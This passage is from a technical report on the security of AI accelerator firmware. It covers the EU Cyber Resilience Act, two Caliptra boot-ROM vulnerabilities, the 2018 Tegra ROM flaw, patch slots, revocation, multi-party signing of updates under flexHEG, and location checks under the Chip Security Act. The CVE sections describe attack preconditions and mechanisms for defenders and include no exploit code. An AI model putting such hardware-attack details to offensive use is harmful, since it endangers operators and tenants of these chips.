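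On 1 October 2026, NVIDIA began publishing its bulletins on GitHub in formats that include CSAF, a standard for machine-readable security notices. An operator with a good inventory could use these files to find affected machines automatically, without relying on a forum or news article for the right version.

Purchase contracts can set a deadline for each step. A buyer could require the vendor's signed release within 30 days of the upstream fix and the server maker's package 15 days later, with shorter limits for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A tenant could require the operator to update 95% of its machines within another 30 days. Nearly every machine would have the fix within 75 days of the upstream fix's publication, compared with a mean of 100 in the first example. The contract should require regular figures on the share of machines updated. Tenants can check the figures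 for their own machines through attestation.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

A small buyer has little power to negotiate such terms, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, imposes some of them on manufacturers. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties from 11 December 2027.

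A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

The Act requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected time in use if that is shorter. If a product is expected to be used for more than five years, the support period should be longer too. Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later. Security updates must be free, except for some custom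 products, and should be separate from new features where technically feasible.

**The Act very probably covers accelerators sold in the EU.** It applies to hardware and software whose intended or foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network, so a GPU in a server qualifies. Its list of "important" products, which face stricter conformity checks, includes processors and custom chips with security-related functions. But classification depends on a product's core function, so an accelerator that merely contains a root of trust probably stays in the ordinary category.

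The Act's support rules largely don't apply to two groups of accelerators. A chip that a cloud company builds for itself and only rents out probably doesn't count as a product on the market. Units sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, although the reporting duties still cover them. An H100 bought in 2024 therefore has no support period guaranteed by the Act.

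A company that integrates shared code such as Caliptra into a chip is the manufacturer of the finished chip and has to handle flaws in the components it uses. If it finds a flaw, it must tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has developed. This duty should help fixes from private forks reach the upstream project.

The Act would shorten only part of the exposure calculated above. It requires repairs "without delay" but sets no number of days, and a flaw that nobody is known to exploit does not trigger the 24-hour report. It also does not require operators to install updates. The EU's NIS2 rules require cloud and data-center providers to apply security patches within a reasonable time, but they also set no fixed number of days.

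## Dealing with flaws in code that cannot be changed

A flaw in mutable firmware leaves the chip exposed until the operator installs a fix, but a boot ROM cannot be updated, so a flaw there normally remains until the chip leaves service.

Manufacturers accept that the ROM cannot be changed because earlier code checks each piece of code on the chip, and nothing runs before the ROM. If an update could replace the ROM, some other code would have to check the replacement, and that code would then be the first to run and have the same problem. Building the first code into silicon avoids this, but it means that neither an attacker nor the manufacturer can change it.

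The US non-profit MITRE runs a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses. One entry, *CWE-1310*, which an Intel engineer submitted in 2020, treats the lack of any means to patch ROM code as a weakness in its own right. It recommends two remedies: signed patches that the chip applies at its next boot, and small patches stored in fuses. MITRE rates both as only moderately effective, because the code that sets up the hardware and checks a patch's signature can never be patched itself.

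### CVE-2026-11835: verified code that may not be the code that runs

On 4 August 2026, the Caliptra project disclosed a flaw in the code that ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 use for hitless updates of Caliptra's runtime firmware.

Version 2.1 cut Caliptra's mailbox, its memory for incoming commands, to 16 KiB (16,384 bytes) in subsystem mode. The keys and signatures at the front of a firmware image alone take up 16,588 bytes, based on the field sizes in CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification, so the image has to be held in a staging area outside the core. This is probably why the flaw affects 2.1 and not 2.0.

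The integrator sets the staging area's proper address in the chip's wiring, but an update request also supplies an address. *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that the ROM did not compare the two. The ROM could therefore verify an image in memory that another processor could change before the ROM loaded it. Attestation would still report the digest of the image the ROM had verified, even if that image had since changed.

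An attacker needs several things first:

- The chip uses Caliptra in subsystem mode with one of the two affected ROMs.
- The attacker already controls the firmware of the MCU, the subsystem's second microcontroller.
- The MCU can write to unprotected memory that Caliptra can also reach.

These conditions explain the medium score of 5.6, despite the record's high rating for possible damage to integrity. An attacker who controls the MCU can already do a lot of harm. The flaw also gives them control of the runtime firmware, which signs the chip's attestation reports, so they could hide the rest of the intrusion from a remote verifier.

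The second condition was easier to meet on a chip that also had CVE-2026-5818, which let MCU firmware skip verification during an update. Runtime 2.1.1 fixes that flaw but does not change the ROM.

A cold boot should remove the altered runtime, which exists only in memory, provided the MCU also starts with sound firmware. Before then, the verifier may have one clue, because Caliptra's cumulative register should still gain an entry for the update. An update that nobody ordered is a reason to demand a cold boot, even if every digest matches.

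### What integrators can do, and whether any chip is affected

ROM 2.1.2 does not have the flaw, according to Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026). An integrator whose chip is still in design can switch to that version and should not need new circuits, because CHIPS Alliance lists all 2.1 ROMs as compatible with the 2.1 hardware.

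According to OpenCVE's page on the flaw (2026), the official record contains no solution or workaround. The page adds recommendations that it labels as AI-generated. One is to upgrade the ROM, which is impossible on a finished chip. Another is to stop untrusted firmware from writing to the staging memory, which is sound because it removes one of the preconditions. Neither is the project's own advice, and the place to look for that is the project's advisory, GHSA-49mm-5gq5-v97f.

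**It is unknown whether any manufactured chip contains the affected ROM.** No public source identifies one, and Caliptra's licence does not require companies to announce which version they used.

Few affected chips were probably in use when the flaw became public, because designing, making and testing a chip around a finished ROM usually takes many months. The release tags in OSV's entry (2026), including ROM 2.1.0, date from 7 February to 19 March 2026. But a company could have sent its design to the factory that spring, and chips with the flaw could then reach customers in 2027.

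A buyer should ask for the ROM's full version number, because "Caliptra 2.1" covers both the flawed and the repaired ROMs. Automated tools may misjudge which versions are flawed. For CVE-2026-5818, OSV's machine-extracted range marks 2.1.1 as fixed, but its description lists that version as affected.

### CVE-2026-11836: an update that repairs half a flaw

The Caliptra project disclosed a second ROM flaw on the same day. As the section on forks explained, Caliptra did not check which device a debug-unlock token was for. The same faulty function was in the ROM and in the mutable firmware, so the repair comes in two parts. Lutra Security's *Production Debug-Unlock Token Verification Missing Device Binding* (2026) gives the first sound versions:

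| Release line | Repaired mutable firmware | Repaired ROM |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0.2 | 2.0.3 |
| 2.1 | 2.1.1 | 2.1.2 |

Suppose an operator installs firmware 2.1.1 on a chip with ROM 2.1.0. The new firmware rejects an unlock token meant for another device. But the ROM also handles unlock requests at reset, before any firmware has loaded, and it still accepts the token. A scanner that checks only the firmware version would wrongly report the chip as repaired.

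The practical risk here is small, and the integrator can reduce it further on finished chips by tightening access to its signing service and logging every token. Attestation reports also show when a chip is unlocked.

### The Tegra boot ROM of 2018

Nobody has reported an attack through either Caliptra flaw. An older case, in NVIDIA's Tegra processors for consumer and embedded devices, shows what can happen when a ROM flaw is found in products people already own.

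The Tegra boot ROM had a recovery mode that accepted commands over USB. A coding mistake let an oversized transfer overwrite memory and run the sender's code before the chip locked anything. Katherine Temkin reported in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that this compromised the whole root of trust and exposed secrets in the fuses. According to Security Affairs, the flaw affected every Tegra chip before the 2016 X2, including the one in the Nintendo Switch.

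SiliconANGLE (2018) reported, based on Temkin's account, that NVIDIA could make minor patches to the ROM in the factory but not afterwards. NVIDIA could therefore fix new chips of the same design, but not those it had already sold.

The consequences depended on who held the device. An attacker needed physical access to the USB connection, and NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2018) reported no known malicious compromise. On the Switch, the person with physical access was usually the owner, and Temkin's group was building alternative system software that used the flaw.

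Companies that used Tegra chips in their products responded very differently. Cisco (2018) issued software that permanently disabled the recovery mode on its affected devices, which blocked the attack but also removed a means of repair. Toradex's *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018) told buyers of its computer modules that the company planned no action, because the flaw mattered only to customers who used secure boot. Customers who did use it had to ask Toradex for help.

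The X2 did not stay safe. Red Hot Cyber describes later research that extracted its boot ROM and found another serious, unfixable flaw in the USB recovery mode.

Accelerators in a guarded data center are much harder to reach than a games console. But for a regulator or tenant who doesn't trust the operator, the two cases are more alike, because the root of trust is supposed to constrain the operator, who holds the device.

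### Choices before and after manufacture

| Choice | Helps chips already made? | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ROM | No | Functions move to mutable firmware or disappear | Flaws in the code that stays |
| Formal verification | No | Specialist work before the design is final | Anything nobody specified |
| Patch slots in fuses | Yes, if the designers included them | Chip area, and a new way to alter the ROM's behaviour | Large repairs; flaws in the patching code |
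| Workaround in later firmware | Sometimes | Often a lost function | Attacks before that firmware loads |
| Restrictions by the integrator | Only if the settings can change | Less freedom in sharing memory | Flaws that need no outside access |
| New silicon | No, it replaces them | New chips and months of delay | Old chips until someone removes them |
| Withdrawn trust | Yes | Sound chips lose confidential work too | The flaw itself |

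**A smaller ROM** gives attackers less code to attack. The flaws above were all in recovery, updates and debug unlocking, which are services added around the basic task of checking a signature at a cold boot. This suggests cutting such services first. Caliptra's ROM has accumulated many of them. CHIPS Alliance's specification lists 17 commands that the ROM can handle before firmware loads, several of them for transferring a device to a new owner.

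Each command in the ROM is there for a reason. For example, engineers need to unlock a chip for debugging when its firmware will not start, so the ROM has to support unlocking. Moving debug unlocking into mutable firmware would make it repairable, but would also let replaceable code open the debugging port. Shrinking Caliptra's ROM helps little if the same functions reappear in the ROM of the integrator's MCU.

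**Formal verification** uses mathematical proof to show that code has a stated property for every possible input, whereas tests check only some inputs. The difficulty is stating the right property. The code behind CVE-2026-11835 would have passed a proof that the ROM always hashes an image before running it, if the proof assumed that memory stays the same between two reads. The proof needed to show that the ROM runs exactly the bytes it hashed, even when another processor can write to the memory.

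CVE-2026-11836 shows a similar problem with specifications. CHIPS Alliance's ROM document lists the checks on a debug token, including signatures that cover the device identifier, but no step compares that identifier with the chip's own. The list also omits the comparison with the random challenge, which the code performs correctly. A proof that the code followed this list would not have found the flaw.

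The extra hardware testing under way for Caliptra 2.2 will not fill this gap. According to CHIPS Alliance's conference programme, lowRISC, Google and Microsoft are feeding random inputs to individual blocks, such as the encryption engine and the processor core, and measuring how much of each block's behaviour the tests cover. This should find more errors inside the blocks, but is unlikely to reveal a ROM that trusts memory another block can change.

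**A workaround in later firmware** is the cheapest remedy for finished chips, where possible. For CVE-2026-11835, an integrator would have to find out whether the runtime has access to the staging address before the ROM uses it. If so, a new runtime could reject a bad address. The chip must then also reject the old runtime, or an attacker could reinstall it to bypass the check.

CHIPS Alliance's release page lists a security version number of 0 for the firmware in every Caliptra release line, although runtime 2.1.1 fixed a high-severity flaw. An integrator that wants to block 2.1.0 apparently has to assign a higher number when it signs its own build. The ROM has no security version number, so no fuse setting can mark a ROM as too old.

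**Restrictions by the integrator** can make a ROM flaw unexploitable without changing the ROM. A bus filter that stops the MCU from writing to the staging area during an update would prevent exploitation of CVE-2026-11835 if it covered all the memory from which Caliptra might load an image. Caliptra's subsystem already has a similar rule for the MCU's own program memory, which CHIPS Alliance reserves for Caliptra until Caliptra gives the MCU access.

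The filter is easiest to add during design. On a finished chip, the integrator can add it only if the filter's settings are adjustable, and then something other than the MCU's mutable firmware must set and lock them. Otherwise, an attacker who controls that firmware could remove the restriction.

**Replacing the chip** is the only complete repair, and buyers usually pay for it. At an assumed price of $30,000 per accelerator, replacing the 10,000 in the earlier example would cost $300 million, not counting lost computing time. Chip companies more often correct the next production run and leave existing devices in use. Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning ECDSA Secure Boot Issue*, for example, promises a hardware fix in future versions of four microcontrollers. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, warns that devices with an unpatchable root of trust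 may have to be retired.

For CVE-2026-11835, most operators would do better to keep the MCU firmware up to date, restrict access to the bus and do a cold boot before sensitive jobs than to replace their chips. A verifier that distrusts the operator has less reason to accept these measures, because the operator has local access and plenty of time to look for a way into the MCU.

### What a patchable ROM adds for an attacker

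A patch slot in fuses typically stores an address in the ROM and a replacement instruction. When the processor is about to read that address, the hardware supplies the replacement instead. If each slot takes 48 bits, 16 slots would fill 768 fuse bits, compared with 512 for Caliptra's factory secret. If a missing check takes ten instructions to add, those 16 slots have room for only one such repair. Larger patches have to come from memory outside the ROM, and the ROM then needs code to load them and verify their signatures.

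Caliptra's specification lists no patch slots among its main fuses, and leaving them out is defensible. Anyone who can write to a slot can change the code that checks signatures, perhaps with one instruction that skips the check. An attacker who steals the key that authorizes patches controls the root of trust on every chip that accepts that key, which is worse than most of the flaws the slots would repair.

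Patching also makes a ROM's version a less reliable guide to which code ran. The server company Oxide (2021) found an undocumented block for patching ROM in a microcontroller from NXP. The block could fix bugs after manufacture, but because of it nobody could be completely sure that the same code ran at every boot. The chip also used a security technology that separates secure code from ordinary code. Arm had barred a similar patching feature of its own from chips with that technology, because remapping memory can break the separation. In Oxide's experiments, a reset cleared the patches, which limited the danger.

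The patching hardware can also fail by not applying patches. MITRE gives an example from a chip design that was deliberately flawed for a 2021 security competition. The design had a patchable ROM and a switch to select it, but both positions of the switch led to the original ROM. No patch would have had any effect, and a reviewer who checked only that a patchable ROM existed would have missed the flaw.

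A vendor that includes patch slots should therefore document them, lock them before any mutable firmware runs, and include their contents in the boot measurements. It should also test them with a real patch before production. With those safeguards, a few slots are probably worth having in a chip meant for many years of service. They are harder to justify in a very small ROM that outsiders have examined thoroughly.

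### Withdrawing trust and refreshing certificates

If nobody can repair a chip, verifiers can stop trusting its attestations. The vendor can revoke the certificate that confirms the chip's identity, or a verifier can reject the chip under its own policy. The chip still computes, but tenants who require attestation will no longer send it secrets or work.

Revoking every chip with the affected ROM is the right response when a flaw exposes the factory secret, because anyone with a copy can imitate the chip. The Tegra flaw exposed secrets stored in fuses in this way. Revocation is a drastic response to CVE-2026-11835, whose record does not describe a leak of that secret. It would stop owners from running confidential work on machines nobody has attacked. A verifier could instead accept these chips for ordinary jobs and require a recent cold boot for sensitive ones.

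Either policy requires knowing which chips have the bad ROM. Caliptra's certificates contain no ROM digest, so the vendor should keep a list that links each chip's serial number to its ROM version, and give it to verifiers. An operator that retires an affected chip can also have the ROM erase the factory secret from the fuses, using a command that CHIPS Alliance provides for decommissioning. After that, the chip can never prove its original identity again, and nobody who buys it second-hand can extract the secret.

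Two Microsoft engineers, Emre Karabulut and Vishal Mhatre, are due to propose a less final option at the Open Compute Project summit on 15 October 2026. A Caliptra chip normally keeps the same identity for life. Under their proposal, as CHIPS Alliance summarises it, the hardware would create a new identity by generating a new certificate chain from secrets that never leave the chip and binding it with an additional "wrapper" key. Each new identity would be cryptographically separate from the previous one, and the design would need little extra fuse storage.

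Such a refresh could help after an attacker has stolen a key from one identity, or when a chip changes owners. It could not repair the ROM, so a chip with ROM 2.1.0 would still lack the same check under its new certificates. If a flaw had exposed the internal secrets, the new identity might be no safer than the old one, depending on whether the attacker also had the wrapper key.

The operator also has to decide whether to give the chip a new certificate, and would naturally rely on an attestation report. The separate protocol from Google and AMD for installing operators' certificates does this by tying a new key to the device's attested state. If the chip's runtime has been altered, the report could show the digest of sound firmware, and the operator would issue a new certificate to a compromised device. Before certifying any chip that may have the affected ROM, an operator should therefore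 cold boot it with known good firmware.

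## Deciding who may approve an update

Whoever can sign an accelerator's firmware can change most of what the chip does to protect its users. A signed release could open a tenant's protected memory to the server's administrator, or drop fault records before the tenant's driver receives them. Attestation would not reveal the change if the vendor also published matching reference values. A reviewer's approval of the chip's isolation and logging is therefore reliable only until the next signed update.

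An approval rule has to stop harmful updates without delaying fixes. Requiring more approvers makes a harmful update less likely, but it also gives more people the chance to delay a fix.

### Four ways to share the signing power

| Arrangement | Who can block a fix | Who can approve a harmful change | If a thief has one key | If a government compels a signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor key alone | The vendor | The vendor | The thief can sign for every chip that accepts the key | One order to the vendor is enough |
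| Vendor plus owner (Caliptra) | Either of them | Both together | The thief still needs the other key | The order has to reach both |
| Transferable ownership (OpenTitan) | The chip maker for the first layer, the owner for the rest | The same party in each layer | The thief can sign for that layer | One order is enough for each layer |
| Several signers, *k* of *n* | Any *n* − *k* + 1 signers | Any *k* signers | The thief needs *k* keys | The order has to reach *k* signers |

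In all four arrangements, someone also has to deliver the signed file to the chip. The operator normally controls delivery and so can decline to install any update. To use a stolen key, a thief also needs access to the machine or to the operator's supply of updates.

Approval is fastest when the vendor holds the only signing key. NVIDIA, for example, is the only signer of the security firmware on its Hopper GPUs. But if that one key is stolen, every customer can be affected. In 2023, attackers published data stolen from MSI, which makes PCs and motherboards. Binarly found private keys in the data for Intel Boot Guard, which a PC's processor uses to check the first firmware it runs, and linked them to 116 MSI products. MSI could not switch machines it had already sold to a new key, because their fuses hold a digest of the matching public key. On Caliptra chips, the vendor could revoke the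 stolen key, but someone would have to burn a fuse on each chip.

Vendors can keep signing keys in hardware security modules, which sign data without revealing the key. This makes a key hard to copy, but an intruder in the vendor's build system can still submit bad firmware for signing. A transparency log, which publicly lists signed firmware, would help the vendor detect this because it could compare the log with the releases it meant to make.

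A government may also order a vendor to sign software. In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write and sign a version of its phone software that would help the FBI guess a suspect's passcode. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case in March after it got into the phone another way. No higher court decided whether such an order is lawful, so a chip vendor cannot be sure it could refuse one.

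In Caliptra, an owner that has set its own keys is a real second approver. The vendor's two signatures protect only against a broken algorithm, because one company holds both keys. The owner's approval protects less against a government when the owner is a cloud company subject to the same courts as the vendor.

Owner approval does little for a regulator that distrusts the owner. It even lets the owner refuse firmware that would report more about the owner's conduct. A tenant is in a similar position, because neither approver represents it.

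OpenTitan distinguishes the company that makes the chip from the owner that controls most of its software. The boot ROM checks a first layer signed by the chip maker, and that layer checks the next one against the owner's key. To sell the chip, the current owner signs a request to unlock it. The buyer then installs a configuration containing its own keys and signs a request to activate it. From then on, the chip accepts the buyer's code instead of the seller's.

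This suits hardware that changes owners, and it lets an owner repair its own code without waiting for the chip maker. But anyone who steals the unlocking key can transfer the owner's chips to someone else, and an owner that loses its keys may be unable to update the chips. The chip maker also keeps control of the layer below the owner's code, so buyers still have to review that layer.

### Approving changes that cannot be undone

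Raising the minimum firmware version in the fuses is irreversible, so it needs stricter approval than installing a release. A vendor acting alone could use it to disable customers' chips, and an operator with a veto could keep a flawed version available for later use.

The chip should refuse to raise the minimum firmware version above the one it is running, so that at least one working release always remains. Each request to raise the minimum should name one chip and one new minimum, and carry signatures from both the vendor and the operator. Tenants and regulators do not need to sign these requests, since they can check the minimum through attestation.

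### How flexHEG would approve updates

flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is a proposal to put joint approval into AI chips. It would let a developer prove claims about its work, such as the amount of computation in a training run, without showing an inspector the model or the data. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding an open-source secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to each accelerator.

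The secure processor, which later work calls the guarantee processor, sits between the accelerator and everything outside it. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and block or encrypt them. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets and blows fuses that permanently disable the accelerator. When the aim is to check past use, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept a simpler enclosure that only shows signs of tampering. A promise about future use needs the enclosure that disables the accelerator, because the owner could otherwise break the device open and keep using it.

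In an interlock design, the guarantee processor has direct access to the accelerator's data path, so its checks do not depend on the accelerator's own firmware. This would help a treaty body considerably, since it could leave much of NVIDIA's or AMD's closed code unreviewed and concentrate on one small open processor.

Putting the two papers together, an update would work roughly like this:

1. The developers publish the source of the new firmware, and chip owners can compile it themselves.
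2. The authorised parties sign the release. The processor accepts it only with *k* signatures out of *n*.
3. The owner loads the file. The chip does not have to contact a regulator, so it could work in a building with no outside network connection.
4. If the owner installs no update for a set period, perhaps three months, the processor stops the accelerator from running.
5. An owner that objects to the new rules can return to a permanently approved baseline version, which might only limit how many chips work together.

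Different kinds of update could require different signers. An update could also change the rules for accepting later ones, which is dangerous because under a 3-of-5 rule, three signers could use one update to remove the other two. Changes to the list of signers should require more signatures than an ordinary repair, and a waiting period in which owners can object.

The compulsory update in step 4 gets repairs onto every chip, which few other arrangements can do. It also lets signers shut down every accelerator by approving nothing for three months. Petrie and colleagues recognise the related danger that signers could force ever stricter rules on owners, and offer the baseline version as protection. But a permanently approved version has the same weakness as a boot ROM. If someone finds a serious flaw in it, the signers must either keep approving the flawed version forever or break the promise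 that owners can always go back to it.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of flexHEG is feasible, but they leave open whether it can withstand a state-level attacker without making accelerators too expensive. They say little about how to monitor the factories that make the processors and enclosures, beyond suggesting measures such as random inspections. They leave the choice of rules to whoever adopts the system. Petrie and Aarne's list of future projects includes most of the system: the enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor, an accurate record of the computations a chip performs, and automatic checks on that record.

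Petrie and Aarne want deployment by 2027, but estimate that a version built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work to displace older chips in frontier AI development. Adding parts to existing accelerators would be quicker. Changing only the firmware would be among the fastest options, but the scheme would then depend on the limited hardware security the chip already has, and auditors would find it harder to confirm what firmware on a proprietary chip does.

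### A worked example with five signers

Suppose five organisations each hold one key. An attacker controls each signer with probability 0.05, and each signer is unreachable with probability 0.1 when an urgent fix needs approval. Assume for now that these events are independent.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker needs at least three signers. The probability of having three, four or five is:

*10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012*

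The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four signers out of five. Three absences also block a fix. If each signer has a 0.1 chance of being absent, the probability of a block is the same sum with 0.1 in place of 0.05 and 0.9 in place of 0.95, which gives about 0.009. Under a 5-of-5 rule, a single absence blocks a fix, so the probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

| Rule | Attacker can approve a harmful release | Absences hold up an urgent fix |
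|---|---|---|
| One signer | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.0025 | 0.19 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.023 | 0.0005 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0012 | 0.009 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00003 | 0.08 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.41 |

On these numbers, a harmful release and a delay are both less likely under 3-of-5 than with a single signer. The 2-of-2 rule, which resembles Caliptra's vendor-and-owner arrangement, makes a harmful release 20 times less likely than a single signer does but nearly doubles the chance of a delay.

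The last column gives the chance that a fix is delayed. If each signer had a fresh 90% chance of being reachable every day, even the 5-of-5 rule would add less than a day on average, compared with the 100 days that the average accelerator stayed exposed after a public fix in the earlier example. A signer that refuses is a much bigger problem than one that is away, and under 5-of-5 a single refusal blocks the fix for good.

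### Why real signers fail together

The small probabilities in the table come from multiplying the signers' individual probabilities of failure, which is valid only if the signers fail independently. Suppose all five keep their keys in the same model of hardware security module, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it exposes every key. The probability of a harmful release then rises from 0.0012 to about 0.011 under 3-of-5, and from almost zero to 0.01 under 5-of-5. Requiring more signatures therefore barely reduces the risk when the signers share a weakness.

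If three of the five signers are in one country, its government can compel a majority. An intruder in the vendor's build system could also get five valid signatures without stealing any key, if all five signers sign a binary that the vendor built. Each signer should therefore reproduce the build from source before signing, which requires access to the code.

Money can reduce independence too. If the vendor pays all the signers, any that refuses a release puts its income at risk.

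Several signers can also be absent at once, during a public holiday, a network failure or a war. Choosing signers from rival countries lowers the risk that one government controls three of them, but makes it more likely that several refuse for political reasons. For firmware that only protects tenants, signers from the vendor, the operator and some independent laboratories are probably enough. A treaty would need signers from rival states, and its members would have to accept the greater risk of deadlock.

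Adding signers also increases the number of people who learn about a flaw before it is published. Signers need to understand a repair to judge it, so each has to be included in the embargo and could leak or exploit the flaw.

### Emergency approval

In the example, an emergency procedure that accepts two signatures instead of three cuts the chance that absences hold up a fix from 0.009 to 0.0005, but raises the chance of a harmful release about 20-fold, from 0.0012 to 0.023. An attacker with two keys would declare an emergency, so the whole arrangement is only as secure as its easiest approval route, however rarely honest signers use it.

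The emergency power should be narrower than the normal one. Operators can isolate machines, and verifiers can stop accepting a flawed version, without anyone signing new firmware. If the chips do need new code, two signers could approve a temporary release that expires after, say, 14 days unless a third signs it. This limits how long a harmful release can run, though not what it does in that time. To enforce the expiry, the chip needs a clock that the operator cannot set back. Accurate timekeeping is one of flexHEG's design goals, but accelerators that take the time from the host would have to count something else, such as hours of operation.

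Signers under pressure may approve a release they have hardly read. They can reduce that risk by having staff on call, a tested way to rebuild the code, and a rule that an emergency release contains only the repair. A reviewer can check a 20-line change in an afternoon, but not a full release that includes it.

### The Chip Security Act

A legislature can affect firmware without holding a signing key if it requires vendors to build in a function. The main US proposal of this kind is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in 2025 to detect the smuggling of AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found about $1 billion of NVIDIA chips had reached China illegally in three months.

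**The Act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law.** The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March. By November, the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that leaders of both chambers then agreed to attach it to the final defence bill, and that the last committee chairman whose consent they needed gave it on 3 December. Congress still had to pass that bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. Two measures attached alongside the Act mainly restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment.

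Some accounts make the Act sound stricter than its published text. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a duty on chipmakers to track their processors. The text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill on 28 June would give the Commerce Department a choice. It would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-center AI chips, and several kinds would qualify:

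- regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from a US company, or another that the department trusts, that it still controls all its chips
- location checks through software or firmware
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) also reads the committee's version as potentially covering audits, legal attestations or location trackers. The final text may differ, since *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated revised wording in November. Eastland's sources said the changes to the bills were minimal.

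The June text does not specify who should review the firmware for location checks or who may sign updates to it. It would not direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside set areas), or hardware changes for location checks, and it would not apply to chips inside the United States.

### What a location check asks of the firmware

In the method Transformer describes, a "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip answers with proof of its identity. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip corresponds to at most 100 kilometres of distance. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia and the server is in Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer through fibre. Slow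 networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

That reasoning fails if the chip's private key can leave the chip. A smuggler could copy the key to an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would answer in time while the accelerator ran in Shenzhen. The check therefore depends on the same root of trust as attestation.

### The case for and against built-in controls

Supporters of location checks argue that controls based on paperwork have not stopped chip smuggling. Shell companies import chips legally into a third country, relabel them, send them to China and disappear. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau has few staff to trace these shipments, and location checks would reduce the work. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, Representative John Moolenaar also presents the checks as a way to deny adversaries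 computing power.

NVIDIA replied to proposals for built-in controls with "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." An industry group that includes NVIDIA also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* gives fuller reasons for opposing the 2025 version of the bill. Attackers who found a flaw in the mechanism the bill would require could learn where sensitive government and military systems are, or disable them if the mechanism included a kill switch. Location methods can also be spoofed or imprecise, and a correct location does not show who controls a chip inside a foreign cloud.

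The Center compares the plan to the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. The next year, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious design flaw that let users defeat the government's access and still use the encryption. The case is therefore better evidence that people will evade such controls than that outsiders will break in through them.

Several of the Center's objections are weaker against the 2026 text, which does not require a kill switch or new hardware for location checks. The June wording states that nothing in the section may be construed to *direct* the department to require kill switches or backdoors, and it leaves the department's other export powers intact. That is narrower than the description in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill and says it "explicitly forbids" both.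 Later reviews could also lead to stronger mechanisms, though the department would have to prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

The objection about new flaws remains strong for any version that uses firmware. Vendors would probably ship the same firmware everywhere to avoid maintaining two sets, so a mistake in the location code could reach American chips that the Act exempts.

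NVIDIA has since moved part of the way towards location checks. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November the company said it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs ("neoclouds") to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software, which has an open-source version, checks the location and integrity of GPUs and already monitors more than 100,000 of them. The requirement is consistent with NVIDIA's objection to kill switches because customers install the software knowingly and under contract. The software is weaker than a control inside the chip because a smuggler can decline to run it, and NVIDIA would then learn that a GPU had stopped reporting but not where it had gone.

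### What both positions mean for review and updates

Accelerator firmware need not change if Commerce chooses inspections or signed statements. Firmware location checks would require new code, which needs the same review as the code that signs attestation reports, including a test of whether someone can copy the key. Faults in the new code would also need quick repair, because one could make thousands of properly located chips look smuggled. The June text allows companies "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism before they may have to report such a failure.

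Location checks also conflict with owner approval. A smuggler with the owner's key could refuse an update that adds a location check. A government could ask vendors to stop requiring the owner's signature, but honest operators would then lose their protection against a stolen vendor key. It would be better to let owners refuse but to treat a chip that runs outdated firmware as unverified, which would prompt an inspection or stop further sales to that customer.

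Opponents of built-in controls have their own reason to want open review, because a vendor that can sign firmware can add a kill switch to many chips already in use, whether or not any law requires one. NVIDIA has promised not to add one, and the promise may well be sincere, but customers cannot check it while the security firmware is closed. Publishing the source of the boot, attestation and location code, with builds that outsiders can reproduce, would let customers test that promise and let Commerce test whether the location check works.
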